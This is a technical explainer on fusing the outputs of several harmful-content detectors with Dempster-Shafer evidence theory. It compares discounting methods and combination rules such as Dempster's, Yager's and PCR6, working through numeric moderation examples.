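The single rate gives too much weight to A's high scores and too little to its low scores. At a score of 0.6, using the contextual rates instead shifts the evidence from favouring "harmful" to favouring "benign".

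### Estimating rates from labelled posts

A detector's accuracy on labelled posts overstates its reliability because an unreliable detector can still be right by luck. *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms* (Pichon, Mercier and colleagues, 2015) makes this objection to an earlier method that estimates reliability from a confusion matrix. If a detector with discount rate α guesses when it is unreliable, and its guesses are right half the time, its accuracy is (1 − α) + α/2, so α should be twice its error rate.

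A confusion matrix can give several estimates of a classifier's reliability. *Sur l’ajustement d’une fonction de croyance par une matrice de confusion*, by Mercier, Elouedi and Lefèvre, compares three on a table of 38 objects of four types. The first is the source's overall accuracy, 0.76 (29 of 38 correct). The second is its accuracy on each true type (1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9), which can serve as contextual reliabilities. The third measures how far the source's outputs for each type are from a perfect record. It raises one of the two values of 0.6 to 0.67, because the errors on that type were spread over three other types instead of concentrated on one. When a classifier has only two possible answers, all errors on a type go to the other answer, so the third estimate equals the second.

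For a harmful-or-benign frame, setting discounts from accuracy by true class means using the false-positive rate as α_B and the miss rate as α_H. With Amazon Comprehend's error rates on ToxiGen, a flag would put 0.93 on harmful and a "benign" label would put only 0.48 on benign. It is sensible for a flag to carry more weight, but 0.93 is too high. The service flagged 48.1% of the hateful texts and 7.2% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 6.7. The likelihood-based conversion in the first step therefore gives benign a plausibility of 0.072 / 0.481, or 0.15, and leaves 0.85 on harmful. On a dataset that is half hateful, 0.85 gives the correct probability of harm, 87%, while 0.93 gives 93%. Dividing the false-positive rate by the detection rate corrects α_B, and dividing the miss rate by the share of benign posts left unflagged corrects α_H.

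Another approach is to search for the rates that best reproduce the labels. Elouedi, Mellouli and Smets (2001) proposed choosing the discount that minimises the distance between the labels and the pignistic probabilities, which divide each set's mass equally among its answers. With two answers, the pignistic probability of harm is the mass on harmful plus half the ignorance. The quantity to minimise is:

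error = the sum, over all labelled posts and both answers, of (pignistic probability − truth)²

Here the truth is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the incorrect one. For a detector that returns only labels, the minimum is at a discount rate of twice its error rate, which matches the guessing model. If the detector's accuracy is 50% or lower, the best discount rate is 1.

Mercier, Quost and Denœux replace the pignistic probability with the plausibility of each answer. Fitting contextual rates then becomes a least-squares problem that standard software can solve efficiently. Pichon and colleagues prove that one rate per answer is enough under this criterion, since adding rates for groups of answers can't reduce the error. They also advise matching the criterion to the decision rule. For a label-only detector with an accuracy of 0.9, the plausibility criterion gives a single discount rate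 of 0.1, while the pignistic criterion gives 0.2.

Fitting can also bring back the base-rate error. When the only possible answers are harmful and benign and the detector returns only labels, the plausibility criterion sets α_B to the share of the detector's flags that are wrong, which depends on how common harm is. Suppose the detector catches 90% of harmful posts and flags 5% of benign ones, on a stream where 2% of posts are harmful. About 73% of its flags are wrong, so the fitted α_B is 0.73. If the operator later combines the discounted masses with the prior, the rarity of harm is counted twice, and the calculated probability that a flagged post is harmful is 2.7% instead of the correct 27%. Fitting the discount rates on equal numbers of harmful and benign posts gives an α_B of about 0.05 and a final probability of 28%, which is close enough for most purposes.

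An operator who combines several detectors can fit all their discount rates at once to minimise the error of the combined result. For two sources that provide independent evidence, Mercier, Quost and Denœux multiply the discounted plausibilities of each answer, compare the product with the truth, and sum the squared differences. In their example with two sensors and four objects, the second sensor's discount rate for helicopters is 0 when they fit it alone and 1 when they fit it together with the first. Four objects are far too few to judge either sensor, as they acknowledge, but the example shows that a jointly fitted rate measures how useful a detector is alongside the others, not how reliable it is on its own. A platform that replaces one detector should therefore refit the rates for all of them.

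The evidence that class-specific rates improve results is mixed. In *A Study on Class-Specifically Discounted Belief for Ensemble Classifiers*, Johansson, Boström and Karlsson tested them on 27 public datasets with random forests of 25 decision trees. Each tree returned only its preferred class. The researchers assigned that class a mass of 1 and discounted it according to the tree's reliability, estimated from examples left out of the tree's training. They measured reliability either as the tree's overall accuracy or, in the class-specific version, as the share of its predictions of that class that were correct.

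The comparison covered weighted voting, Dempster's rule and a modified Dempster's rule that takes account of a prior common to all the classifiers. The table shows how many datasets favoured each kind of reliability, leaving out ties:

| Combination method | Class-specific | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 11 | 8 |
| Dempster's rule | 12 | 14 |
| Modified rule, uniform prior | 12 | 11 |
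| Modified rule, class frequencies as prior | 17 | 8 |

Johansson and colleagues conclude that class-specific reliability is an advantage, but none of these four differences is statistically significant. Among all the pairs they tested, the only significant result was that the modified rule with class-specific reliability beat Dempster's rule with overall accuracy 15 to 5, and those two methods differ in both the rule and the discount. The pattern is consistent with the base-rate problem, because the share of correct predictions for a class depends on how common the class is, and class-specific reliability helped most under the rule that adjusts for class frequencies. The datasets also differed from those in moderation, since the trees in each forest were trained on the same small tabular dataset.

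Discounting by reliability had a small effect in a more recent test. In *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues treated each feature of a dataset as a source and based its reliability on its squared error on the training labels. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 87.02% without discounting to 87.28% with it. Most of the method's advantage came from how it constructed the masses, which suggests that an operator with limited time should work on constructing the masses before refining the discounts.

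All these estimates require labels, but some methods do not. For example, *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) discounts sources that conflict with the others. A neural network can also learn its own discounts, although in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) the learned discount stayed near zero even for a source with corrupted inputs.

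### Counting the same doubt twice

A calibrated score already reflects the detector's mistakes. Of the posts that A scores 0.9, 10% are benign, which is why A assigns 0.1 to benign. If the operator also discounted A by 0.1 for the same mistakes, the pignistic probability of harm would fall to 0.86, although 90% of such posts in the record are harmful. Johansson and colleagues applied their own method only to plain labels. They question whether its use of accuracy to set discounts would suit classifiers that return probabilities, since accuracy doesn't measure how good the probabilities are.

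Fitting the rate to labels avoids this mistake. If the scores are perfectly calibrated on the labelled posts, the fitted rate is 0, because any move away from the calibrated value increases the expected squared error. The rate becomes positive only if the scores are too extreme. Suppose B returns only scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and after a version change its scores point to the correct class 71% of the time instead of 80%. The pignistic criterion then gives a rate of 0.3, the same as B's rate in the worked example. An operator with enough recent labels to show that the scores are too extreme could recalibrate B instead, and keep the discount for doubts that the labels do not cover, such as a language missing from the sample.

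Double counting can also happen with ignorance. If the first step already assigned a large ignorance mass because the platform had few similar posts, a discount for the same shortage repeats the adjustment. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this by discounting sources more heavily the more ignorance they already had. Used alone, this discount reduced average accuracy from 87.02% to 86.65%. Combined with the reliability discount, it did not reduce accuracy, which was 87.34%. Mercier, Elouedi and Lefèvre similarly warn that an operator who has used a confusion matrix to build the masses should not reuse it to discount them as if it were new information.

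Even a justified discount can have a large effect when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a score of 0.2 on a stream with 2% harmful posts gave masses of 0.925 on harmful and 0.075 on benign before the operator restored the prior. The final probability of harm is 20% without a discount and 10% with a discount rate of 0.1. For three independent detectors with that score, the same rate reduces the combined probability from 97% to 78%.

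This happens because the discount treats an unreliable detector's output as fully compatible with any post. When almost every post is benign, evidence of harm is surprising, so combining it with the prior makes it much more likely that the detector is unreliable. In the single-detector case, the probability that the detector is reliable falls from 0.9 to about 0.45. An operator should therefore check how a proposed discount rate affects the final probabilities, with the prior included, because a rate that looks modest in the discounted masses may erase much of the evidence for harm.

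### Detectors that are worse than chance

Discounting can remove a misleading detector's influence, but it can't reverse the detector's scores. Pichon and colleagues show that contextual discounting can raise the plausibility of an answer as far as 1, but can't lower it. Yet a detector that is usually wrong still carries information. Suppose a moderation API returns the probability that a post is safe, and the platform mistakenly reads it as the probability of harm. A discount rate of 1 would discard the scores, whereas reversing them would restore a useful detector.

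Pichon and colleagues handle such cases by separating a source's relevance from its truthfulness. An irrelevant source provides no information, and an untruthful one provides the opposite of the information it has. The second term does not imply an intention to deceive, since it also covers a biased sensor. If β is the probability that the source is truthful, the correction is:

corrected m(A) = β × m(A) + (1 − β) × m(the answers not in A)

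They call this operation negating. If a detector's flags are right only 20% of the time in a balanced sample, setting β to 0.2 turns a flag with a mass of 1 on harmful into masses of 0.2 on harmful and 0.8 on benign. The operator should apply this correction before any discount. Discounting first would put ignorance mass on the whole frame, and because no answers lie outside the frame, negating would then move part of that mass to the empty set, which represents a contradiction.

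Other versions are contextual. One reverses a source only for certain answers, and another, contextual reinforcement, lowers plausibilities instead of raising them. Pichon and colleagues tested these two and contextual discounting on 5,000 synthetic examples in five classes. They used a third of the data to train a nearest-neighbour classifier, a third to fit the corrections and a third for testing. All three corrections improved the classifier on the three classes that overlapped and made no difference on the two that were easy to separate. The experiment supports fitting a correction to labelled data, but it does not show that reversing a source works better than discounting it.

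A platform that calibrates its detectors against its own labels rarely needs a separate truthfulness correction. If a high score is more common on benign posts than on harmful ones, its likelihood ratio is below 1, and the conversion in the first step already treats the score as evidence that the post is benign. Negating is more useful when the operator has set the masses by hand or knows of a specific fault, such as the swapped API score.

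Reversing a detector's scores based on a small sample is risky. A detector that guesses at random has about a 17% chance of getting three or fewer of ten posts right, so a poor record on ten posts may be bad luck. The errors may also be concentrated in one type of post. A detector that mistakes counter-speech for hate may be wrong about most of the counter-speech it sees but right about most other posts, so reversing all its scores would create far more errors than it corrected.

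### Failures hidden by an overall rate

Contextual discounting separates posts by their true answer, but a detector's reliability also depends on features the platform can observe, such as language, topic and the group a post mentions. Suppose 95% of posts are in a language that a detector handles with 92% accuracy, and 5% are in a dialect where its accuracy is 60%. Overall accuracy is 90.4%, so doubling the error rate gives a discount rate of 0.19. Under the same guessing model, the correct rates are 0.16 for the main language and 0.80 for the dialect. Using the overall rate for every post therefore gives the detector about four times as much weight as it should have on dialect posts. The overall rate is almost right for most posts, and an operator who watches only average accuracy has little reason to suspect a problem.

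*Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a probabilistic method for combining sources. If a source's credibility doesn't depend on the input's context, decisions can become unreliable when sources disagree. As a remedy, the paper describes a neural network that adjusts the combination to each input's context.

A simpler remedy is to keep a separate record for each language or topic, with separate rates for harmful and benign posts where there are enough labels. The operator can look up a post's language before choosing the rates, but doesn't yet know whether the post is harmful. *Classifier fusion based on cautious discounting of beliefs* estimates reliability separately for every item, using the classifier's performance on the most similar items in the training data. This avoids defining the groups in advance, but it depends on a similarity measure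 that places posts in the same dialect near each other.

Smaller groups provide fewer labelled posts for each estimate. Johansson and colleagues deal with this by adding one to the number of correct predictions and two to the total, so three correct predictions out of three count as 80% rather than 100%. With no labelled posts, the estimate is 50% and the guessing model gives a discount rate of 1, so the detector has no influence on posts from that group until the platform has labelled some of them.

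## Combining classifiers that disagree

The third step multiplies the discounted masses. With two possible answers there is a shortcut: multiply the detectors' plausibilities for each answer, then subtract the product of their ignorance masses. For the example post, A, B and C give:

- harmful: 0.91 × 0.86 × 0.28 − 0.006 = 0.213
- benign: 0.19 × 0.44 × 0.92 − 0.006 = 0.071
- ignorance: 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006

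These masses sum to 0.29, and the other 0.71 is conflict. Almost half of the conflict comes from a single product, in which A and B support harmful and C supports benign (0.81 × 0.56 × 0.72 = 0.33). Discounting has reduced the conflict from 0.91, but it still makes up most of the mass. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) points out that many of the theory's combination rules share this multiplication and differ in where they assign the conflicting mass.

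### Where each rule puts the conflict

Dempster's rule drops the conflict and divides the remaining masses by 0.29, which gives 0.735 for harmful, 0.245 for benign and 0.021 for ignorance. The ignorance is lower than that of any single detector, even though the detectors disagree sharply. This makes sense only if the sources are distinct and all reliable, as the rule assumes. *Information Fusion using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) states this assumption for the unnormalised version of the rule.

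Smets's unnormalised rule skips the division and leaves the conflict as a mass of 0.71 on the empty set. In Smets's model, this mass can mean that the true answer is missing from the frame. That interpretation doesn't fit a frame of harmful and benign, which together cover every post, but on a frame of specific violations the mass might indicate a kind of harm that the policy doesn't list. Smets's model still divides by 1 − κ when computing probabilities for a decision, so the pignistic probability of harm is 0.745 under both rules.

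Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance mass. Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, describe this as an extra discount, which Yager applies because results from conflicting sources are unreliable. Applying the rule to all three detectors at once gives a belief in harm of 0.213 and a plausibility of 0.929.

Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that both sources are right when their answers overlap and that one of them is right when they don't, so it gives each contradictory product to the union of the conflicting sets. When the only answers are harmful and benign, that union is the whole frame, and the rule is identical to Yager's. The two rules can differ when there are three answers, such as hate speech, harassment and benign. If one detector supports hate speech and another supports harassment, Dubois and Prade's rule assigns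 the product to {hate speech, harassment}, while Yager's rule also leaves open the possibility that the post is benign.

The disjunctive rule takes the union of every pair of sets, including those that overlap. It assumes only that at least one source is reliable. In the example, the combined mass on harmful is only the product of the three detectors' masses on it, 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.08, or 0.036. Adding a detector that puts all its mass on the whole frame would reduce this to zero, because the union of any set with the whole frame is the whole frame.

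The table compares the results for A, B and C. The last two rows show averaging methods, which work differently.

| Method | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Smets (unnormalised) | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.006 | 0.710 |
| Yager, and Dubois and Prade | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.716 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.955 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.483 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0 |
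| Average, then Dempster | 0.693 | 0.289 | 0.018 | 0 |

Yager's result seems to describe this post best, but his rule also assigns mass to ignorance when detectors agree. Suppose five independent detectors each put 0.8 on harmful and 0.2 on benign. The combined mass on harmful is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and Yager's rule moves nearly all the rest to ignorance. Belief in harm therefore falls from 0.8 with one detector to 0.33 with five that agree, whereas Dempster's rule raises it to 0.999.

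κ measures contradictory mass, which is only a rough guide to disagreement. Two detectors that both assign 0.6 to harmful and 0.4 to benign have a κ of 0.48, even though they agree exactly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*. They argue that κ includes only the mass on sets that don't overlap and doesn't reflect how the sources distribute mass within larger sets.

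*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) raises a different objection to Yager's rule, that mass on the whole frame "does not offer useful decision insight". Its alternative moves the conflicting mass to specific groups of targets. This doesn't help when there are only two possible answers, because no group is larger than a single answer but smaller than the whole frame. The objection is also weaker in moderation than in air defence, because a platform can often send an unclear post to a reviewer.

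Inagaki (1991) proposed a compromise, a family of rules that runs from Yager's to Dempster's and beyond as one parameter increases. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing the parameter. An operator could fit it to labelled posts, but would then have one more parameter to keep up to date.

### Proportional redistribution

The proportional conflict redistribution rules, which Smarandache and Dezert developed, return each contradictory product to the answers that produced it. PCR5 is the most elaborate of the five versions they first proposed. For two sources, *Tracking object's type changes with fuzzy based fusion rule* (2009) gives the formula, which starts from the unnormalised mass m₁₂(X) and adds a share of each conflict:

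m(X) = m₁₂(X) + the sum, over all sets Y that do not overlap X, of [m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y))]

Detectors A and C show how it works. Their unnormalised masses are 0.235 on harmful, 0.155 on benign and 0.020 on ignorance, with a conflict of 0.590. Most of the conflict, 0.583, comes from A's 0.81 on harmful and C's 0.72 on benign. PCR5 divides that product in the ratio 0.81 to 0.72, so harmful receives 0.309 and benign 0.274. It divides the remaining 0.007, from A's mass on benign and C's mass on harmful, in the same way. The results are:

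| Rule, for A and C alone | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.573 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
| Yager | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.610 |
| PCR5 | 0.547 | 0.433 | 0.020 |

PCR5 leaves the two answers closer together than Dempster's rule does, which seems reasonable for a near tie, but it also leaves less ignorance. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) presents this as a merit, because the whole frame is consistent with every answer and so should not receive any of the conflicting mass. It is a drawback for a platform that wants to use the ignorance mass to identify unclear posts, because the combined result has less ignorance than either detector's even though the two detectors contradicted each other.

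Three or more sources can be combined with either PCR5 or PCR6, a later version by Martin and Osswald. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that the two rules differ when several sources in a contradictory product support the same answer. In the largest such product for A, B and C, two detectors support harmful. PCR5 multiplies their masses (0.81 × 0.56 = 0.45) and weighs the result against C's 0.72, so harmful gets only 39% of the product. PCR6 adds the masses (0.81 + 0.56 = 1.37), so harmful gets 66%. PCR6 is the better choice here because a second detector that supports harmful should not reduce harmful's share.

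### Averaging the masses

An operator can also average the detectors' masses, which avoids multiplication and therefore conflict. Sentz and Ferson trace one version to Shafer's 1976 book, where he suggests discounting highly conflicting sources and then averaging their belief functions. For A, B and C, the plain average is 0.483 on harmful, 0.317 on benign and 0.200 on ignorance.

Averaging has two drawbacks. First, it can't accumulate evidence. If two independent detectors each assign 0.9 to harmful, their average is 0.9, while Dempster's rule gives 0.99. Second, it lets an uninformative detector dilute the others. If the platform added a detector with all its mass on ignorance, averaging it with A would lower the belief in harm from A's 0.81 to 0.41. Dempster's rule would leave it at 0.81.

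Murphy (2000) restores the accumulation by averaging the masses and then combining copies of the average with Dempster's rule, one copy for each source. In the example this gives 0.693 for harmful, slightly less than Dempster's rule alone. The method only partly corrects the dilution, since A and the empty detector would still produce a belief of only 0.63. According to Li and colleagues, Deng and colleagues (2004) replace the equal weights with weights based on the distance between sources, so a source far from the others counts for less. In the example that source is C, and reducing its weight would help if C had missed a new slur but do harm if A and B had both mistaken counter-speech for hate.

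### Zadeh's counterexample

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, who imagined two doctors with conflicting diagnoses. For a moderation version, suppose that a platform files every harmful post under one main violation, so the frame has three categories: hate speech, harassment and threat. One detector assigns 0.99 to hate speech and 0.01 to threat. The other assigns 0.99 to harassment and 0.01 to threat. The detectors overlap only on threat, where the product of their values is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting products and rescales this one to 1. The platform would then be certain that the post is a threat, although each detector gave that category only 1%.

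Other rules avoid this result, and Daniel works out two of them in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*. Yager's rule leaves 0.0001 on threat, the shared category, and 0.9999 on ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.9801 on {hate speech, harassment}, the pair of answers the sources favour. A plain average gives 0.495 to each of those answers and 0.01 to threat.

Discounting also works, and it keeps Dempster's rule. With a discount rate of 0.1 for both detectors, each puts 0.891 on its preferred category, 0.009 on threat and 0.1 on ignorance. Combining them gives 0.47 to hate speech, 0.47 to harassment, 0.05 to ignorance and 0.01 to threat. Even a rate of 0.01 lowers threat to about 0.015.

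Combining the detectors without discounting assumes that both are reliable. Even a small discount has a large effect because it allows for the possibility that one isn't. At a rate of 0.1, the probability that both are reliable starts at 0.81. If both were reliable, their masses would be compatible only one time in 10,000. If at least one were unreliable, their masses would always be compatible. Conditioning on compatibility therefore reduces the probability that both are reliable to about 0.0004, and threat loses nearly all its support.

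### Whether the inputs are at fault

Defenders of the rule, notably Rolf Haenni, reply that the problem in Zadeh's example is the inputs rather than the rule. *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* (Haenni, 2002) questioned the proposed replacements, and a 2005 paper by Haenni addressed Zadeh's example directly. On this view, assigning zero mass to harassment and to every set that contains it means that harassment is impossible. If one detector has correctly ruled out harassment and the other hate speech, a threat is the only answer left, however unlikely it seemed before.

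Daniel accepts the result when both sources are reliable and independent, but distinguishes two other situations. In one, the sources are only partly reliable, and the operator should account for that. In the other, somebody has converted sound opinions into masses badly. To illustrate, Daniel gives the first doctor 0.10 of ignorance and the second 0.14, with another 0.05 on a pair of diagnoses. Dempster's rule then assigns 0.550 and 0.353 to the two favoured diagnoses and 0.013 to the shared one, a plausible result.

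Haenni's remodelling leads to a similar answer. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example in the documentation for the statistical language R, uses it and obtains the result of the disjunctive rule. The two favoured diagnoses each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the shared one about 0.02.

The reply is logically correct. The result also isn't a defect specific to Dempster's rule, since multiplying the same numbers as ordinary probabilities, with an even prior, gives the same certainty. But the argument requires very precise inputs. If each detector had given 0.001 instead of zero to the other's preferred category, and 0.989 to its own, the combined mass on threat would fall from 1 to 0.05. Few classifiers have scores that are accurate to the third decimal place, and an interface that rounds to two decimals would turn 0.001 into zero. With a discount of 0.1, threat gets about 1% in both versions,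 so discounting removes both the paradox and the sensitivity to small changes in the scores.

Daniel also concedes that sources in practice are often only partly reliable and partly independent, and does not recommend Dempster's rule when such sources conflict strongly. For moderation, the reply in effect supports discounting every detector, including those with good records.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, who are critics of Dempster's rule, tried to settle the matter by experiment in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. They designed a circuit in which two branches send current through three lights in proportion to the masses in a milder version of the example, 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches on, the simulated currents were in the proportions 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which match the average of the two sources. PCR6 comes fairly close, with 0.486, 0.486 and 0.028. Dezert and colleagues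 conclude that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because currents add when branches join, so the circuit computes an average by design. It has no bearing on whether two classifiers' scores should be added or multiplied.

### The veto of a source that assigns zero

A stronger example from the same paper shows that the problem doesn't depend on high conflict. In moderation terms, suppose one detector puts 0.6 on hate speech and 0.4 on {hate speech, harassment}. A second puts 0.9 on threat, 0.05 on {hate speech, harassment} and 0.05 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule returns the first detector's masses exactly, so the second has no effect. The result would be the same if the second had put only 0.1 on threat. Tchamova and Dezert call this the rule's "dictatorial power" in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*.

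The cause is the same as in Zadeh's example. The first detector gives threat a plausibility of zero, and under Dempster's rule the product of plausibilities stays at zero whatever the other sources contribute. Any single source can therefore rule out an answer. The second detector also doesn't distinguish hate speech from harassment, so once its mass on threat is removed, it contributes nothing to the result. Discounting the first detector by 0.1 raises the mass on threat from 0 to 0.47.

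When the only possibilities are harmful and benign, an undiscounted score of exactly 0 or 1 rules out one of them, whatever the other classifiers return. If C returned 0 for the example post and were not discounted, belief in harm would be 0 despite the scores from A and B. Discounting C at a rate of 0.01 would raise that belief to 0.08, and using C's actual rate of 0.2 would raise it to 0.64.

A discount rate of α leaves every answer with a plausibility of at least α, so a single detector can change the ratio between the plausibilities of harmful and benign by a factor of at most 1/α. This cap is 100 at a rate of 0.01 and 10 at a rate of 0.1. An operator can therefore choose a minimum rate by deciding how far any one detector should be able to move the odds. The cap should not be too tight on a stream where harm is rare, because a correct flag there has to overcome prior odds of perhaps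 49 to 1 against harm.

### Order of combination

Dempster's rule, Smets's version and the disjunctive rule are associative, so the operator can combine the detectors one at a time, in any order, and get the same result. Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and the PCR rules are not associative. This matters when scores arrive at different times, for example when a small model screens every post and a large language model examines some of them later.

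Applying Yager's rule to A, B and C in different orders gives:

| Order | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.716 |
| A and B, then C | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.585 |
| A and C, then B | 0.544 | 0.154 | 0.303 |
| B and C, then A | 0.549 | 0.108 | 0.343 |

The same evidence gives a belief in harm from 0.21 to 0.55, depending on the order in which the detectors are combined. The rule turns early conflict into ignorance, which doesn't offset later evidence, so the last detector combined has too much influence. For example, if A and C are combined first, their conflict moves most of C's evidence for benign to ignorance, leaving little to offset B's evidence.

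Sentz and Ferson credit the standard remedy to Yager and compare it to a running average. Storing the sum and the count lets a new number be added correctly, whereas taking an average of averages usually gives the wrong result. Similarly, the platform can store the unnormalised masses, multiply in each new detector's masses, and move the conflict to ignorance only when it needs a result. This reproduces the first row of the table regardless of the order in which the detectors are added. Smarandache and Dezert call such rules quasi-associative. For PCR6, it is safer to keep every detector's original masses, since each detector's share of a conflict depends on them.

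Denœux also gives a conceptual reason to prefer associative rules. If the combination of two sources captures everything relevant in them, the originals should no longer be needed. Yager's rule fails this test because its ignorance mass doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

### Yager and Dempster inside a neural network

Besides combining trained detectors, a combination rule can serve as a layer in a neural network, where the choice of rule affects training. Antonin Sulc's *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (October 2026) is, to Sulc's knowledge, the first direct comparison of Yager's and Dempster's rules as network layers.

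The network had a shared image encoder and three output heads. Each head produced masses on the individual classes and on the whole frame, and either Yager's or Dempster's rule combined them. Sulc trained five copies of each version on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The versions were about equally accurate, at 94.33% with Yager's rule and 94.26% with Dempster's.

Training relies on gradients, which measure how much a small change in a layer's input changes the output. Very large gradients make training unstable. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, which puts a term with 1/(1 − κ)² in the gradient, so the gradient can grow without limit as sources approach total contradiction. For two sources concentrated on different classes, the largest derivative rose from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to about 4,999 at 0.9998. Under Yager's rule, it was 1.00 at every level of conflict,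 and Sulc proves that it cannot exceed 1. On 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average conflict of 0.75, Dempster's gradients were about seven times as large as Yager's.

To train with Dempster's rule, Sulc had to keep 1 − κ from reaching zero, using a numerical safeguard that has no meaning in the theory. The safeguard evidently worked, given the equal accuracy, but the average conflict on CIFAR-10 was only 0.022, so κ was seldom near 1. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, also trained through the division by 1 − κ. They combined audio and text with Dempster's rule and reached 84.3% accuracy on one benchmark, against 81.7% for the best alternative. They capped the evidence from each source, which always leaves some ignorance and keeps κ below 1. The gradient problem is thus real but manageable, and it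 doesn't arise for a platform that combines the outputs of detectors that are already trained.

Sulc's results on human disagreement are more relevant to moderation. Fifty people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images, and Sulc gave the network no information about how much they disagreed. Sulc then divided the images into five groups by level of disagreement. With Yager's rule, average ignorance rose from 0.008 in the group with the least disagreement to 0.043 in the group with the most. The rank correlation between ignorance and human disagreement was almost as high for Dempster's rule (0.263) as for Yager's (0.278).

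The rules differed mainly in scale. On the most disputed tenth of the images, average ignorance was 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's. Sulc concludes that only Yager's ignorance can be interpreted without recalibration. The advantage is modest, because 0.044 is still low for images that people dispute. An operator who sets a threshold from labelled data could also use either scale.

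A language test gave similar results. In it, 100 people labelled each of 1,514 sentence pairs according to whether one sentence follows from the other. Yager's ignorance averaged 0.076 on the most disputed quarter of the pairs and 0.036 on the least disputed quarter. Its rank correlation with disagreement was 0.346, lower than the 0.390 for entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities. All the figures on human disagreement come from a single trained copy of each network.

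Dempster's rule was ahead at recognising images unlike the training data. Sulc used the ignorance mass to separate CIFAR-10 images from those in seven other datasets, and scored each method by the probability that a foreign image gets a higher value than a familiar one:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Five separate networks (ensemble) | 0.954 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.912 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.895 |
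| Energy score, from the Yager network's raw outputs | 0.863 |
| Yager's rule | 0.860 |

Yager's score also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.055 against 0.012. This may be because Yager's ignorance mass rises both for unfamiliar images and for familiar ones on which the heads disagree, so it is a less specific sign of unfamiliarity. This is a reason for platforms worried about new slurs or dialects to keep conflict and ignorance separate.

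The learned discount that stayed near zero depended on how much each head agreed with the others. When Sulc fed noise to one head, the mechanism ranked that head as the least reliable in all three runs but set its discount rate at only about 0.00003. Sulc suspects that disagreement was too weak a signal because the heads shared an encoder, and thinks a fair test would use independent sources. Until someone runs that test, an operator should set discounts from labelled posts.

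The order of combination mattered little in this network. On CIFAR-10, the three possible outcomes of Yager's rule differed by 0.002 in total mass, and no image changed class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and an average conflict of 0.144, the difference was 0.012. Order has a much larger effect for A, B and C because their conflict is 0.71, so the low averages in Sulc's tests don't show that order is unimportant for posts on which moderation classifiers contradict each other.

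### How much the choice of rule matters

Researchers still disagree about which rule is best justified in theory. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, derive Smets's version of Dempster's rule from the general principle of committing to no more than the evidence supports. Denœux acknowledges that rules such as Yager's may be more robust to high conflict, but objects that they lack a clear justification in Smets's model. Smarandache and Dezert answer that Dempster's rule is justified only under conditions that real applications rarely meet, and admit that "any fusion combination rule is at some degree ad-hoc", including their own.

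The experiments don't settle which combination rule is best either. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) compared ordinary probability with belief functions on a robot's task of mapping whether each patch of floor is free or occupied. Probability did better on every measure in all 15 simulated comparisons. The paper attributes this to Dempster's division by 1 − κ, which slowed convergence. It did not test Dubois and Prade's rule or PCR6.

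Li and colleagues built a rule that behaves more like Dubois and Prade's when conflict is high and more like a weighted consensus when it is low. With decision trees as sources, it had the best average rank on 16 datasets against eight other Dempster-Shafer methods and three gradient boosting methods. But the largest contribution came from weighting each source by its past record in similar cases. Removing this weighting reduced the area under the curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by 5.03%. An operator can get much of this benefit by setting discounts separately for each language or topic, whichever combination rule it uses.

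Dempster's rule has a practical advantage on a stream where harm is rare. If 2% of posts are harmful, the prior is (0.02, 0.98, 0), which conflicts heavily with any evidence of harm. The earlier detector's flag, for example, gives masses of 0.925 on harmful and 0.075 on benign. Combining these with the prior by Dempster's rule gives the correct 20% probability of harm. Yager's rule moves 0.91 of the mass to ignorance, which gives a pignistic probability of 47%. An operator who combines the detectors with Yager's rule should record the ignorance, then use Dempster's rule to combine the result with the prior.

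The most flexible arrangement is to discount every detector, store the unnormalised masses, and report the conflict alongside Dempster's result. For the example post, the belief in harm is 0.735 and the conflict is 0.71. The operator can derive Yager's result from the same stored masses. The operator can also use the conflict as a reason for human review, or treat a rise across many posts as a sign of drift. Even agreeing detectors produce some conflict, so the figure is most useful when compared with its usual level for posts with similar scores.

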